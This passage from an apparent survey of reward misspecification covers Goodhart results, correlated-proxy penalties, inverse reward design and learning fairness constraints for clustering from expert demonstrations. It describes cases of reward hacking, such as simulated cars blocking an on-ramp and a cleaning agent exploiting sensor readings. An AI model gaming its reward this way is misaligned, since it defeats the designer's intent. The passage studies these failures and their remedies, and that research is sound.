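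Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. In the example, b cannot go below 0, so the damage stops at 2.83. Their main theorem is that the true value can fall below any level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The theorem requires that some omitted attribute can fall far enough and that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition excludes some harmless proxies. For example, if the true value were a + b, moving resources from b to a would never change it.

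"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. For every pair of these attributes used as the proxy, the designer's total utility eventually fell below its starting level.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. The two-attribute example has no spare resources, so the system could not act and the value would stay at 3.86. Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whichever attribute is currently worth most per unit. In the example, this means rewarding a and stopping at a = 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the system never wastes omitted attributes and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to respond. Without such assumptions, the policy with the best worst-case outcome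 is to switch the system off immediately. The designer also has to know which attribute matters most at each stage, including attributes nobody has written down, and can use demonstrations and comparisons to find out.

Even a more carefully drafted reward function would leave some things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to business contracts, which are incomplete because covering every contingency is impossible or too expensive, some terms are too costly to enforce, or the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more.

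A proxy can also fail by rewarding more than the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, one that is useful only because it leads to the real goal. The best policy under that proxy stays at the instrumental goal forever, because moving on would earn one large reward followed by a very long wait in an ordinary state, which lowers the average reward.

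### A change in the population

Suppose a lender wants to approve two groups of applicants at the same rate, and writes this down as a rule that each group must get half of all loans. In the first town, 500 people from each group apply for 400 loans. The rule gives each group 200, so both have an approval rate of 40%.

The lender then opens in a second town, where 800 people from the first group and 200 from the second apply for 400 loans. The same rule still gives 200 loans to each group, so the approval rates are now 25% and 100%.

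Equal shares meant equal rates in the first town only because the groups applied in equal numbers. The rule was complete there, and nobody optimised it harder in the second town. A clustering rule designed for California and then used in Texas, discussed in the next section, carries the same risk.

Replacing the written rule with a learned one wouldn't help if all the data came from the first town. With the number of loans fixed at 400, an expert who wants equal shares and one who wants equal rates would give the same demonstrations and comparisons there. Only data from a town with unequal numbers of applicants can distinguish them.

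### Optimisation pressure

A proxy with small average errors can still be a bad target for a system that searches through many options, because the highest-scoring options tend to be ones the proxy greatly overrates. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except that it overrates one option in 10,000 by 10 points. The top 1% of options by proxy score have an average true value of about 2.6, and the top 0.1% have an average of about 3.1. But the top 0.01% are almost all overrated, and their average true value is about 0.

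The outcome of optimising a proxy depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true values have the heavier tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the errors' tail gets heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

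Earlier proofs assumed that a proxy's errors are independent of the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If the errors and the true values both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of outcome. They also construct a case with light-tailed values and heavy-tailed errors in which further optimisation does harm. This theory is hard to apply in advance because a designer would need to know how the errors behave where data is scarce.

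Preference data can introduce such errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted average of how acceptable an answer really is and a spurious feature that people happened to reward. In its two-answer example, the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable answers. A later section covers overoptimisation and sycophancy in language models.

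In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent learned from sensor readings instead of from what it had cleaned, and it found two ways to exploit the difference. Adding a constraint on a cost removed both exploits from the final policy, but the experimenters had designed that cost around the exploits they had already found, so a constraint of this kind gives no protection against an exploit that nobody has seen.

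Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a fixed proxy would have to specify before an extremely capable agent could optimise it safely. They compare such an agent with one that acts at random. The random agent achieves little, but it also lacks the skill to do much harm. A capable agent with an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world in ways that no human would want. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, and prove that avoiding this requires

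bits of information in the proxy ≥ D / p

Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the results of optimising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits about what the designer wants. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so getting this information from comparisons would take at least 4 million of them. One demonstration can supply more than one bit, because it picks one option out of many.

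The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, since reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value and argue that the requirement would probably stay very large, but they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. They also assume that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so the bound doesn't cover a system that keeps asking questions during use.

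Their remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. They prove that, for any amount of information, some combination of proxy and optimisation level does better than the best policy that uses no information. The proof does not show how to find that level.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

To prove results about reward hacking, researchers need a definition that excludes unreasonable proxies. If a designer rewarded a system for the exact opposite of what she wanted, bad results would not show that the system had exploited anything. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose proxies that look right for some familiar pattern of behaviour. The paper represents this pattern by a *base policy*, also called a reference policy. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and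 actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true objective is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally, but cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation under normal driving didn't reveal the problem. The system's own optimisation, rather than a change in the population of drivers, had taken it into situations where the proxy was unreliable.

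This suggests penalising the system for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues derive the objective

proxy return − σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The χ² term (chi-squared) measures how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the base policy does. If r is 1, the penalty disappears. If a policy always takes an option that the base policy takes 1% of the time, √χ² is about 10. If the base policy takes that option only 0.01% of the time, √χ² is about 100. The KL divergence, which language-model developers normally use for this purpose, only doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, so it does much less to discourage very unusual behaviour.

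With r = 0.8, the 1% option must score about 6 standard deviations above the base policy's average before the theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward. The theorem often doesn't guarantee an improvement, but when it does, it rules out reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, and not only in its choice of action in each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at every step looks like a small change, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. These are median true rewards over five runs, in thousands, with the best penalty strength for each method:

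| Policy | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| With a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| With a χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Staying near the base policy also limits how much a system can improve. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalty for moving away from the base policy raised the true reward only from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

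Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise this method for giving only a weak guarantee about the worst case. They instead consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If z is the policy's improvement in proxy return, measured in standard deviations, the two guaranteed improvements in true reward are

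Laidlaw and colleagues: (z − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Liu and colleagues: r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − z²)

Both bounds are positive exactly when z is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²), so the newer bound doesn't certify any additional policies. Its advantage is that it gives the exact worst case, so an algorithm that maximises it will choose between policies differently. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than with the earlier method across five environments, along with competitive true rewards.

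Neither guarantee covers situations that the base policy never reaches, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward there. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained by the earlier method still entered such situations, partly because the network that estimates visit frequencies had too little training. Both methods also need a value for r, which is hard to estimate when nobody can observe the true reward. Liu and colleagues report that there is no principled way to choose it, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The earlier experiments chose settings using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

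### Low error in training and high regret afterwards

Laidlaw and colleagues show that a reward learned from people is also a correlated proxy if it generalises well to new data from the same source. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy optimised for a learned reward will have low regret if the reward's expected error on such data is small enough. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which the policy can have high regret.

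Suppose that in a one-step task, true values run from 0 to 1, and the learned reward is exact for the options that make up 99.9% of the data. The best of these options is worth 0.9. The remaining 0.1% is a single option that is worth 0 but has a learned reward of 1. The average error is only 0.001, yet a system that maximises the learned reward will choose this option and have a regret of 0.9.

In a one-step task where every option makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of ε limits regret to ε/p. In the example this limit is 0.001/0.001 = 1, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.05, the average error would have to be at most 0.00005. A language model can produce so many different answers that most of them make up almost none of the data, so p is close to zero.

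The problem can affect rewards learned from either kind of data, because it depends on the error in the reward and not on how an algorithm learned it. Comparisons are more vulnerable, since an option that never appears in them can receive any score without contradicting any answer. Demonstrations offer some protection within the same environment. If β is 50, a reward that scores the rare option 0.1 above the best common one implies that an expert would demonstrate the rare option about 148 times as often, which the data would contradict. Demonstrations don't offer this protection if the algorithm leaves the rare option out of the options it models as available to the expert, or if the option becomes available only after deployment.

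Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems can persist when developers penalise departures from a base policy. This is compatible with the result on correlated proxies, because that result compares the new policy with the base policy rather than the best possible one, and it does not always guarantee an improvement.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer what a designer wants from her choice of proxy. They assume that she chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so it is evidence about the intended reward only for situations like those.

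The method has three steps. It first works out how the system would behave in the training environment under the written proxy. It then asks how good that behaviour would be under each candidate for the intended reward, compared with the behaviour that other proxies would have produced. Finally it applies Bayes' rule:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate set of weights on features such as distance and terrain, and φ is the average of those features in the behaviour the proxy produces in training. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written.

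The lender example from earlier sections shows why the training environment matters. Suppose β is 50 and the designer could write either "accuracy", which selects rule P, or "accuracy minus the gap", which selects rule Q. If her true w is 0, she writes "accuracy" about 88% of the time, and if it is 1, about 5% of the time. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, seeing her write "accuracy" makes w = 0 about 19 times as likely as w = 1. But if she had tested the proxies only on a population where every rule had the same gap, both would have selected the same rule, and her choice would be no evidence about w.

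Calculating Z(w) is difficult because it requires planning the system's behaviour under every possible proxy. One shortcut is to use a random sample of proxies. Another is to treat the system's training behaviour under the proxy as β expert demonstrations and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The simulated designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass, and her training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which she had not considered. A robot that optimised the proxy as written would drive through the lava if that was the shortest route. A robot using the method sampled several candidate rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst case among them. Since nothing in training showed whether lava was good or bad, some candidates penalised it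 heavily, so the robot avoided it.

The method also worked when the robot had no direct indicator for lava and saw only 50 numerical features of each square, with a proxy fitted to examples of the familiar terrain. All the methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot that took the proxy literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inverse reward design reasoned from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw features. This made it harder to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

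This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. In the lending example from the previous section, where w could be anywhere from 0 to 4, a cautious system would choose rule T over rule S, because T is worth 0.49 in the worst case and S only 0.40. If w is 0, that choice lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Worst-case planning also depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as zero reward, so the experimenters had to choose a reference point and got the best results with the average features from training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer follow-up questions instead of relying on caution alone.

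Later methods aim to get better evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets her write a separate proxy for each environment and combines them as independent evidence, so she doesn't need one that works everywhere. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the system propose new environments that would help distinguish the remaining candidate objectives, which could expose the effects of a population change before deployment. Both methods still rely on a model of how the designer chooses a proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that inverse reward design assumes we know which proxies she could have written and how the system would behave under each.

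The central assumption fails if the proxy already produces bad behaviour in the training environment. The algorithm would then treat blocking the on-ramp, for example, as evidence that the designer wanted it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preference comparisons to handle such cases. Its algorithm trains a policy on the proxy, has a person compare that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the correction is meant to leave both scores unchanged. If not, it mainly lowers the score of the rejected trajectory. The algorithm then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

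These comparisons concentrate on behaviour that optimisation has produced, where a fixed dataset is likely to be least informative. In four simulated tasks, including traffic and glucose control, the method matched or beat every alternative. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone and penalising departures from the reference policy. The method remained competitive even with a random reference policy. For the traffic and glucose tasks, the reference policies came from behavioural cloning on a few demonstrations, so those experiments combined demonstrations with preference comparisons.

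However, all the preferences came from simulated people who followed the Bradley-Terry formula and compared whole trajectories, which were 5,760 steps long in the glucose task. The corrected reward was also still a proxy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised it in the glucose task for longer than they had while making the corrections, performance eventually fell.

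## Recovering a fairness constraint from a few example clusterings

Clustering sorts records into groups of similar ones without labelled examples of the groups. An advertiser might use it to decide who sees which job adverts, or a city to decide which children share a school, so designers often want a fairness constraint on which people are grouped together. In *Learning to Generate Fair Clusters from Demonstrations*, Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) try to recover that constraint when the designer's written version is incomplete. In their illustration, a fairness metric that passes its tests on data from California produces biased clusters in Texas, dividing two groups of people unequally among the clusters.

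A metric can leave out something the designer cares about without anyone noticing, if that thing is correlated with what the metric measures in the test data. Suppose a designer wants similar numbers of green and blue people in every cluster but writes a rule that only balances renters and homeowners. If the test data comes from California, and nearly all the green people there rent while nearly all the blue people own their homes, the rule balances the colours too. But if the rule is then used in Texas, where both groups rent and own at the same rates, a cluster can satisfy it with half renters and half homeowners even if everyone in it is green.

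Galhotra and colleagues ask an expert to cluster a few small subsets of the data and infer her fairness constraint from those clusterings. This is inverse constraint learning in a single step, with a known reward for keeping similar records together.

### The objective and the candidate constraints

In *k-center clustering*, the algorithm picks at most k centres and assigns every point to one of them so that the largest distance from any point to its centre is as small as possible:

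cost = max over all points j of d(j, centre of j)

Suppose we split four people, at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, into two clusters. The best clusters are {0, 1} and {10, 11}, with centres at 0.5 and 10.5 and a cost of 0.5. If the first two people are red, the last two are blue, and every cluster has to be half red, the best clusters become {0, 10} and {1, 11}, with centres at 5 and 6 and a cost of 5. The ratio of the second cost to the first is called the *price of fairness*, and in this example it is 10. Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost*, point out that this ratio has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the two groups move apart.

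Galhotra and colleagues' algorithm chooses from a list of candidate constraints, of which they give three examples:

- *Group proportions*: in every cluster, the share of people with each value of a feature lies between α and β.
- *Equal representation*: people with one specific value of a feature are spread evenly across the clusters, to within a tolerance β.
- *Homogeneity*: at least a share β of the people in each cluster have the same value of a feature. The purpose here is interpretability. A cluster in which 90% of people have the same occupation is easy to describe.

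Each candidate constraint combines one of three types with a feature and a threshold, so a dataset with ten features gives at least thirty candidates.

A demonstration is a subset of at least two points that the expert divides into at most k groups. If she also identifies which cluster of the full dataset each group is part of, the demonstration is *globally informative*.

### From partial clusterings to a constraint

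The main algorithm has five steps:

1. Treat each group in the expert's demonstrations as a separate cluster.
2. Merge the two closest clusters, and repeat until k remain.
3. For every combination of constraint and feature, calculate the threshold that the merged clusters imply.
4. Cluster the whole dataset under each candidate with its threshold, using an existing fair-clustering algorithm.
5. Keep the clustering that is most likely to have generated the demonstrations, meaning the one that best reproduces which points the expert put together and which she kept apart.

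Suppose step 2 leaves five clusters in which 42%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 58% of the people are red and the rest are blue. The tightest proportion constraint that fits is a red share between 42% and 58%. The tightest homogeneity threshold is 50%, because one cluster is evenly split. With only two colours, every cluster meets that threshold, so in step 4 the homogeneity candidate produces the same clusters as no constraint would. If the expert was balancing colours, these clusters will often separate people she put together, and step 5 will favour the proportion constraint.

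The merged clusters only supply the thresholds. Step 4 produces the final clusters from all the data, so they can still be good even if a few merges are wrong.

A single small demonstration can easily suggest the wrong constraint. Suppose the expert wants every cluster to be half red, and her first demonstration groups five people as {red, red}, {blue, blue} and {blue}. She seems to be separating the colours, but two people drawn at random from a large, half-red cluster have the same colour half the time. When a demonstration contains two such pairs, both will match about a quarter of the time. Over a dozen or more demonstrations, mixed pairs are almost certain to appear.

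Galhotra and colleagues offer a greedy method for constraints that have no ready-made clustering algorithm for step 4. It starts with every record in its own cluster, merges clusters until k remain, and then moves records between clusters to satisfy the most likely constraint.

### Why a logarithmic number might be enough

Galhotra and colleagues prove that a number of demonstrations proportional to the logarithm of the number of records is enough to recover the constraint. They assume that the expert's constraint is on the list, the points in each demonstration are a random sample, the expert groups those points exactly as the true constraint requires, and a margin separates the intended clusters.

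Standard sampling theory suggests where a logarithm like this comes from. If a share p of a cluster is red, the red share among m random members is within ε of p except with probability at most

2·exp(−2ε²m)

To get this probability down to 1/n, the number of points m has to be ln(2n)/(2ε²). It grows with n only because we require a lower chance of failure for larger datasets.

The ε² matters more than the logarithm in practice. For a dataset of 4,521 records and an error of at most 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 455 points per cluster, far more than a few examples. Bounds like this are pessimistic, so an algorithm may well succeed with fewer points, but only experiments can support a figure as small as 2 log n.

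### Whether fair clusters are far enough apart

The margin assumption is the hardest to reconcile with fairness. The algorithm needs the margin because no labels connect the groups in one demonstration to those in another, so the algorithm matches them by distance.

*Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* contains an early definition of such a margin. As *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2016) puts it, a clustering has a γ-margin if, for every cluster with centre μ, every member x and every non-member y,

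γ·d(x, μ) < d(y, μ)

When γ is at least 1, every member of a cluster must be closer to its centre than any outsider is. In the four-person example, the unconstrained clusters meet the condition for any γ below 19, because members are 0.5 from their centre and outsiders are at least 9.5 away. The fair clusters fail it because the person at 0 is 5 away from the centre of her own cluster, while the person at 1, who belongs to the other cluster, is 4 away from that centre.

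This can mislead the merging step. Suppose the expert has the fair clusters {0, 10} and {1, 11} in mind. One demonstration contains the people at 0 and 11, another contains those at 1 and 10, and she separates both pairs. This gives the algorithm four groups of one person each. It merges the closest ones into {0, 1}, which is all red, and {10, 11}, which is all blue. The homogeneity constraint then appears to hold perfectly, while the proportion constraint appears to allow anything from 0% to 100% red. Under either constraint, clustering the full data gives {0, 1} and {10, 11} again. This result agrees with both of the expert's answers, so the demonstrations don't reveal that the algorithm has separated the colors she wanted mixed.

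A better demonstration would fix this case. If the expert sees all four people and puts 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, nothing is left to merge. So the margin is sufficient but not always necessary, and merging is safer when the expert's groups are large enough to contain both colours. Very small demonstrations give little protection. With five people drawn at random from five clusters of equal size, the expert makes about 3.4 groups on average, and about two of those contain only one person.

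If the two colours are thoroughly mixed in real data, the fair clusters will be close to the unconstrained ones and may be separated by a margin, but the constraint then changes little and the demonstrations contain little evidence about it. The constraint matters most when the colours live in different parts of the space, because it then has to group distant people together. Esmaeili and colleagues illustrate this with two groups that move apart while the fair clusters stretch to cover the gap. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Clustering*, give school assignment as a realistic case, since race often correlates with where people live. In some of their examples the unconstrained clusters are compact and far apart but the fair ones are not, so finding clear natural clusters in a dataset wouldn't establish that the fair clusters have a margin.

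Globally informative demonstrations avoid the problem because the expert labels the clusters herself, but she then needs to know the clusters of the full dataset. Another option is to make the demonstrations overlap. Gomes, Welinder and colleagues (2011), in *Crowdclustering*, had many workers group small sets of images and put the same images in several sets, since disjoint sets give no information about whether two items in different sets belong together. Random demonstrations overlap very little. If 17 demonstrations each contain five of 4,521 records, fewer than one record on average will appear twice.

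An expert could also cluster a single larger sample, an approach that Ashtiani and Ben-David (2015) analyse in *Representation Learning for Clustering*. Their algorithm looks for a similarity measure, rather than a constraint, under which ordinary k-means clustering reproduces the expert's clustering of the sample. Its clusters for the full data are guaranteed to be nearly as close to the expert's as the best candidate measure could get, even if no candidate fits exactly. The method therefore doesn't require the right answer to be among the candidates, but it needs more data. For linear measures, the sample size is roughly the number of original features times the number of new ones, divided by ε². With ten features reduced to two and an ε of 0.1, that is on the order of 2,000 records.

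### Experiments on three datasets

Galhotra and colleagues tested their method on Bank, Adult and Crime, three public datasets that are common in fairness research. They used five clusters, five points per demonstration and 2 log n demonstrations. The base of the logarithm makes a noticeable difference:

| Dataset | Records | Demonstrations (natural log) | Demonstrations (base 2) | Points the expert groups |
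|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4,521 | 17 | 24 | 85 or 120 |
| Adult | 1,000 | 14 | 20 | 70 or 100 |
| Crime | 1,994 | 15 | 22 | 75 or 110 |

For the Bank dataset, this is between 2% and 3% of the records. If the logarithm is natural, a dataset of a million records would need only 28 demonstrations.

The method identified the constraint from fewer than 2 log n demonstrations, and Galhotra and colleagues report that it built the desired clusters and ran efficiently. They compared the thresholds it recovered with those from other techniques. In a test that required clusters to be both fair and interpretable, they compared it with plain k-center clustering, with homogeneity alone and with equal representation alone. The measure was the F-score, which is

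F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For pairs, precision is the fraction of the algorithm's pairs that belong together, and recall is the fraction of the pairs that belong together that the algorithm finds. In the four-person example, plain k-center clustering has an F-score of 0 because neither of its pairs is in the fair clustering.

Success with so few examples is more plausible for the type of constraint than for its threshold. Suppose a wrong candidate disagrees with the expert on 10% of pairs. It would agree with her on all 17 of 17 independent pairs about 17% of the time, and on all 170 of 170 independent pairs about once in 60 million times. Seventeen demonstrations of five points each contain 170 pairs, but these are not independent, so the real chance is somewhere between the two figures. Even so, a wrong candidate that produces clearly different clusters is unlikely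 to match every demonstration.

Thresholds are harder to recover. Eighty-five points over five clusters is 17 per cluster, and if a cluster is half red, the red share among 17 random members is typically off by about 12 percentage points. The lowest of five such shares will average around 36% even if every cluster is exactly half red, so an algorithm that used it as the lower limit would allow clusters the expert would reject. Sampling 24 points per cluster raises that average only to about 38%.

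Running time depends on the length of the candidate list as well as the amount of data, because step 4 runs a complete fair-clustering algorithm for every candidate. This is fast for three constraints and a few features, but slower for a list long enough to cover most of what an expert might want.

The datasets also have weaknesses. Adult comes from a 1994 census survey, and in *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found idiosyncrasies in it that limit how well results generalize to other data. Dickerson and colleagues complain that fair-clustering researchers rarely explain why a dataset suits clustering, and often choose the number of clusters to demonstrate an algorithm instead of determining how many the data contain.

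### Back to California and Texas

In these experiments, the demonstrations and the final clusters came from the same dataset. In the method's motivating example, the designer moves to a new population, which is a harder test.

If the expert sees only California data, her demonstrations may fit "balance renters and owners" and "balance green and blue" equally well, just as data from the lender's first town fitted both equal shares and equal rates. She would have to cluster some people from Texas, or some of the few Californians for whom renting and colour don't coincide, to show which constraint she intends.

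A correctly identified constraint may also have a threshold that doesn't suit other populations. Suppose the algorithm learns in California, where half the people are green, that every cluster should be between 42% and 58% green. If only 30% of Texans in the data are green, no clustering can satisfy this, because the clusters' shares must average 30%. The expert may have wanted each cluster to resemble the population, which is how Dickerson and colleagues suggest setting the limits, but a pair of fixed percentages doesn't express that goal. *Retiring Adult* provides census data for every US state, so researchers could now run the California and Texas test with real populations.

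### An algorithm in place of the expert

The expert in these experiments was an algorithm with a known constraint, not a human. It produced the true clusters, and the demonstrations were small parts of them. This makes the expert unusually easy to learn from.

The simulated expert has already clustered all 4,521 records when she reveals where five of them went. A person who sees only five loan customers and wants every cluster to be half female can't know which of the five belong together, because that depends on thousands of customers she hasn't seen. She might balance the five in front of her, or group the ones who look alike. *It's just a matter of perspective(s)* (Jain, Seo and colleagues, 2016) describes this as workers lacking the big picture, so that people who see no triangles in their sample will organise it as though triangles did not exist.

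Their own small experiment shows that demonstrators can also disagree. They asked 20 online workers to cluster 25 images of shapes that varied in form, colour and size, and 85% grouped by shape, 10% by colour and 5% by size. Even those who grouped by shape disagreed about detail, with some putting all polygons in one cluster and others separating rectangles from triangles. People presumably disagree at least as much about fairness. Lerner and Ash (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, asked people how a moderator should treat two comments that mention different social groups, and found that answers differed significantly by race, age, political stance, education and LGBTQ+ identity. If one expert's demonstrations mix the colours and another's separate them, the merged clusters could imply limits so loose that they rule out nothing.

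Even a single consistent expert may be hard to match, because fair clusterings are often not unique. Dickerson and colleagues give an example in which two clusterings satisfy the same proportion constraint at almost the same cost, but one assigns the red points to distant centres and the other assigns the blue points to them. If the expert has one in mind and the software in step 4 returns the other, the correct constraint will score badly in step 5. Finding the best fair clustering is also NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Practical software therefore returns approximations, which can differ. An experiment that generates the expert's clusters with similar software will understate this problem.

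Galhotra and colleagues argue that demonstrations are easier to collect than answers about individual pairs, but they did not test this. Some evidence comes from *entity resolution*, the task of deciding which records describe the same thing. In *CrowdER* (2012), online workers did 508 tasks that each involved grouping ten product records and 508 that each involved judging about 16 pairs. Each grouping task took about 15% less time, with similar quality, but workers finished the full set of pairwise tasks first because more of them were willing to do those tasks. On a second dataset with more duplicates, grouping was also faster overall. *Crowdsourced Clustering* (2016) found that for a fixed budget, questions about three items gave better clusters than questions about two, but the survey *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) describes pairwise tasks as simpler and therefore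 more accurate.

These results make the claim plausible for judgements of similarity. A worker can decide whether two product listings describe the same camera without seeing the other listings. But under a fairness constraint, if the worker can't see the other people, deciding whether two people should be in the same cluster is as hard as grouping five.

### Experts whose constraint is not on the list

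Fair clustering has many more notions of fairness than the algorithm's three examples. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (2023) counts more than seven, and notes that most research imposes only one at a time although some applications need several. Some notions do not concern who is in a cluster. *Socially fair* clustering, for instance, minimises the average distance to a centre for whichever group is worst off.

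An expert might also follow no constraint at all. Dickerson and colleagues describe people who value both a short journey and a mixed cluster, with a utility of

(3r − distance) + 3r × balance

where r is a unit of distance and balance runs from 0 for a cluster of one colour to 1 for equal numbers. In one region, mixing the colours means travelling at least 7r. In the other, it costs at most 2r. Imposing equal proportions everywhere gives an average utility of at most 2r, and so does socially fair clustering, which never mixes the colours here. Mixing them only in the second region gives at least 3r.

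An expert who reasoned this way would produce half-and-half clusters in one region and single-colour clusters in the other. The red share would range from 0% to 100%, so the proportion constraint would allow any mix of colours, and no homogeneity threshold above one half would fit either. The algorithm would still return its best match from the list. A poor score in step 5 could be a warning, but a developer would need to set the cutoff in advance.

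Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions, usually one at a time. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) replaces the simulated expert with real people, who rate the fairness of a prediction system from 1 to 7. It models each rating as a noisy, weighted mixture of several fairness notions, so nobody has to follow exactly one, though the notions still come from a fixed list. *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) infers fairness preferences for classification and transfers them to new domains.

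The most direct progress on the California and Texas problem comes from outside fairness research. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (Simonis, 2026) describes a tool that learns constraints for scheduling and similar problems from examples of good and bad solutions. The tool finds the constraints that hold in each problem instance, then keeps only those that hold in all of them. Every numerical threshold must come from the input data, either directly or by a formula. In one test problem, a solution is a grid of zeros and ones, and in one instance every row contains exactly five ones. "Five per row" would be wrong for a grid of another size. The tool compares instances of 20 sizes, finds that a row rule holds in each with a different number, and keeps the rule without the number. Applied to clusters from several states, the same idea could turn "42% to 58% green"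 into "close to the state's own share". The tool is still limited to a list of 50 constraints, and it does not handle mislabelled examples.

Language models make it possible to cluster without a formal list. Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering*, use a model to extend a small amount of expert guidance about text, for example by generating further constraints on what belongs together. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) has a model group items by a criterion stated in ordinary words, without a predefined measure of similarity. This helps a designer who can say what she wants, but it is less clear that it helps with a limit she has never put into words. Neither method has a theorem about how many examples are enough.

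Dropping the list entirely would not by itself be an improvement. Ashtiani and Ben-David show that for any clustering, some measure of similarity makes it the best one. An algorithm that could choose any measure would therefore fit every demonstration perfectly and learn nothing about the remaining records. Robotics researchers face the same choice when they infer where a robot may not go. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) do not predefine the constraint's form, but they have to assume instead that points far enough from everything the expert did are probably forbidden.

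## Recovering fairness trade-offs from decisions and from comparisons

Galhotra and colleagues' clustering algorithm picks one constraint from a list, so it can't describe an expert who would accept a slightly wider gap between groups for better predictions. Lenders and admissions boards often make such trade-offs. Two methods try to recover these trade-offs for *classifiers*, which sort people into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Both describe the expert by the weights she puts on accuracy and on measures of fairness between groups. Blandin and Kash infer the weights from thousands of decisions, while Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, infer them from choices between pairs of classifiers.

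### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

*Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

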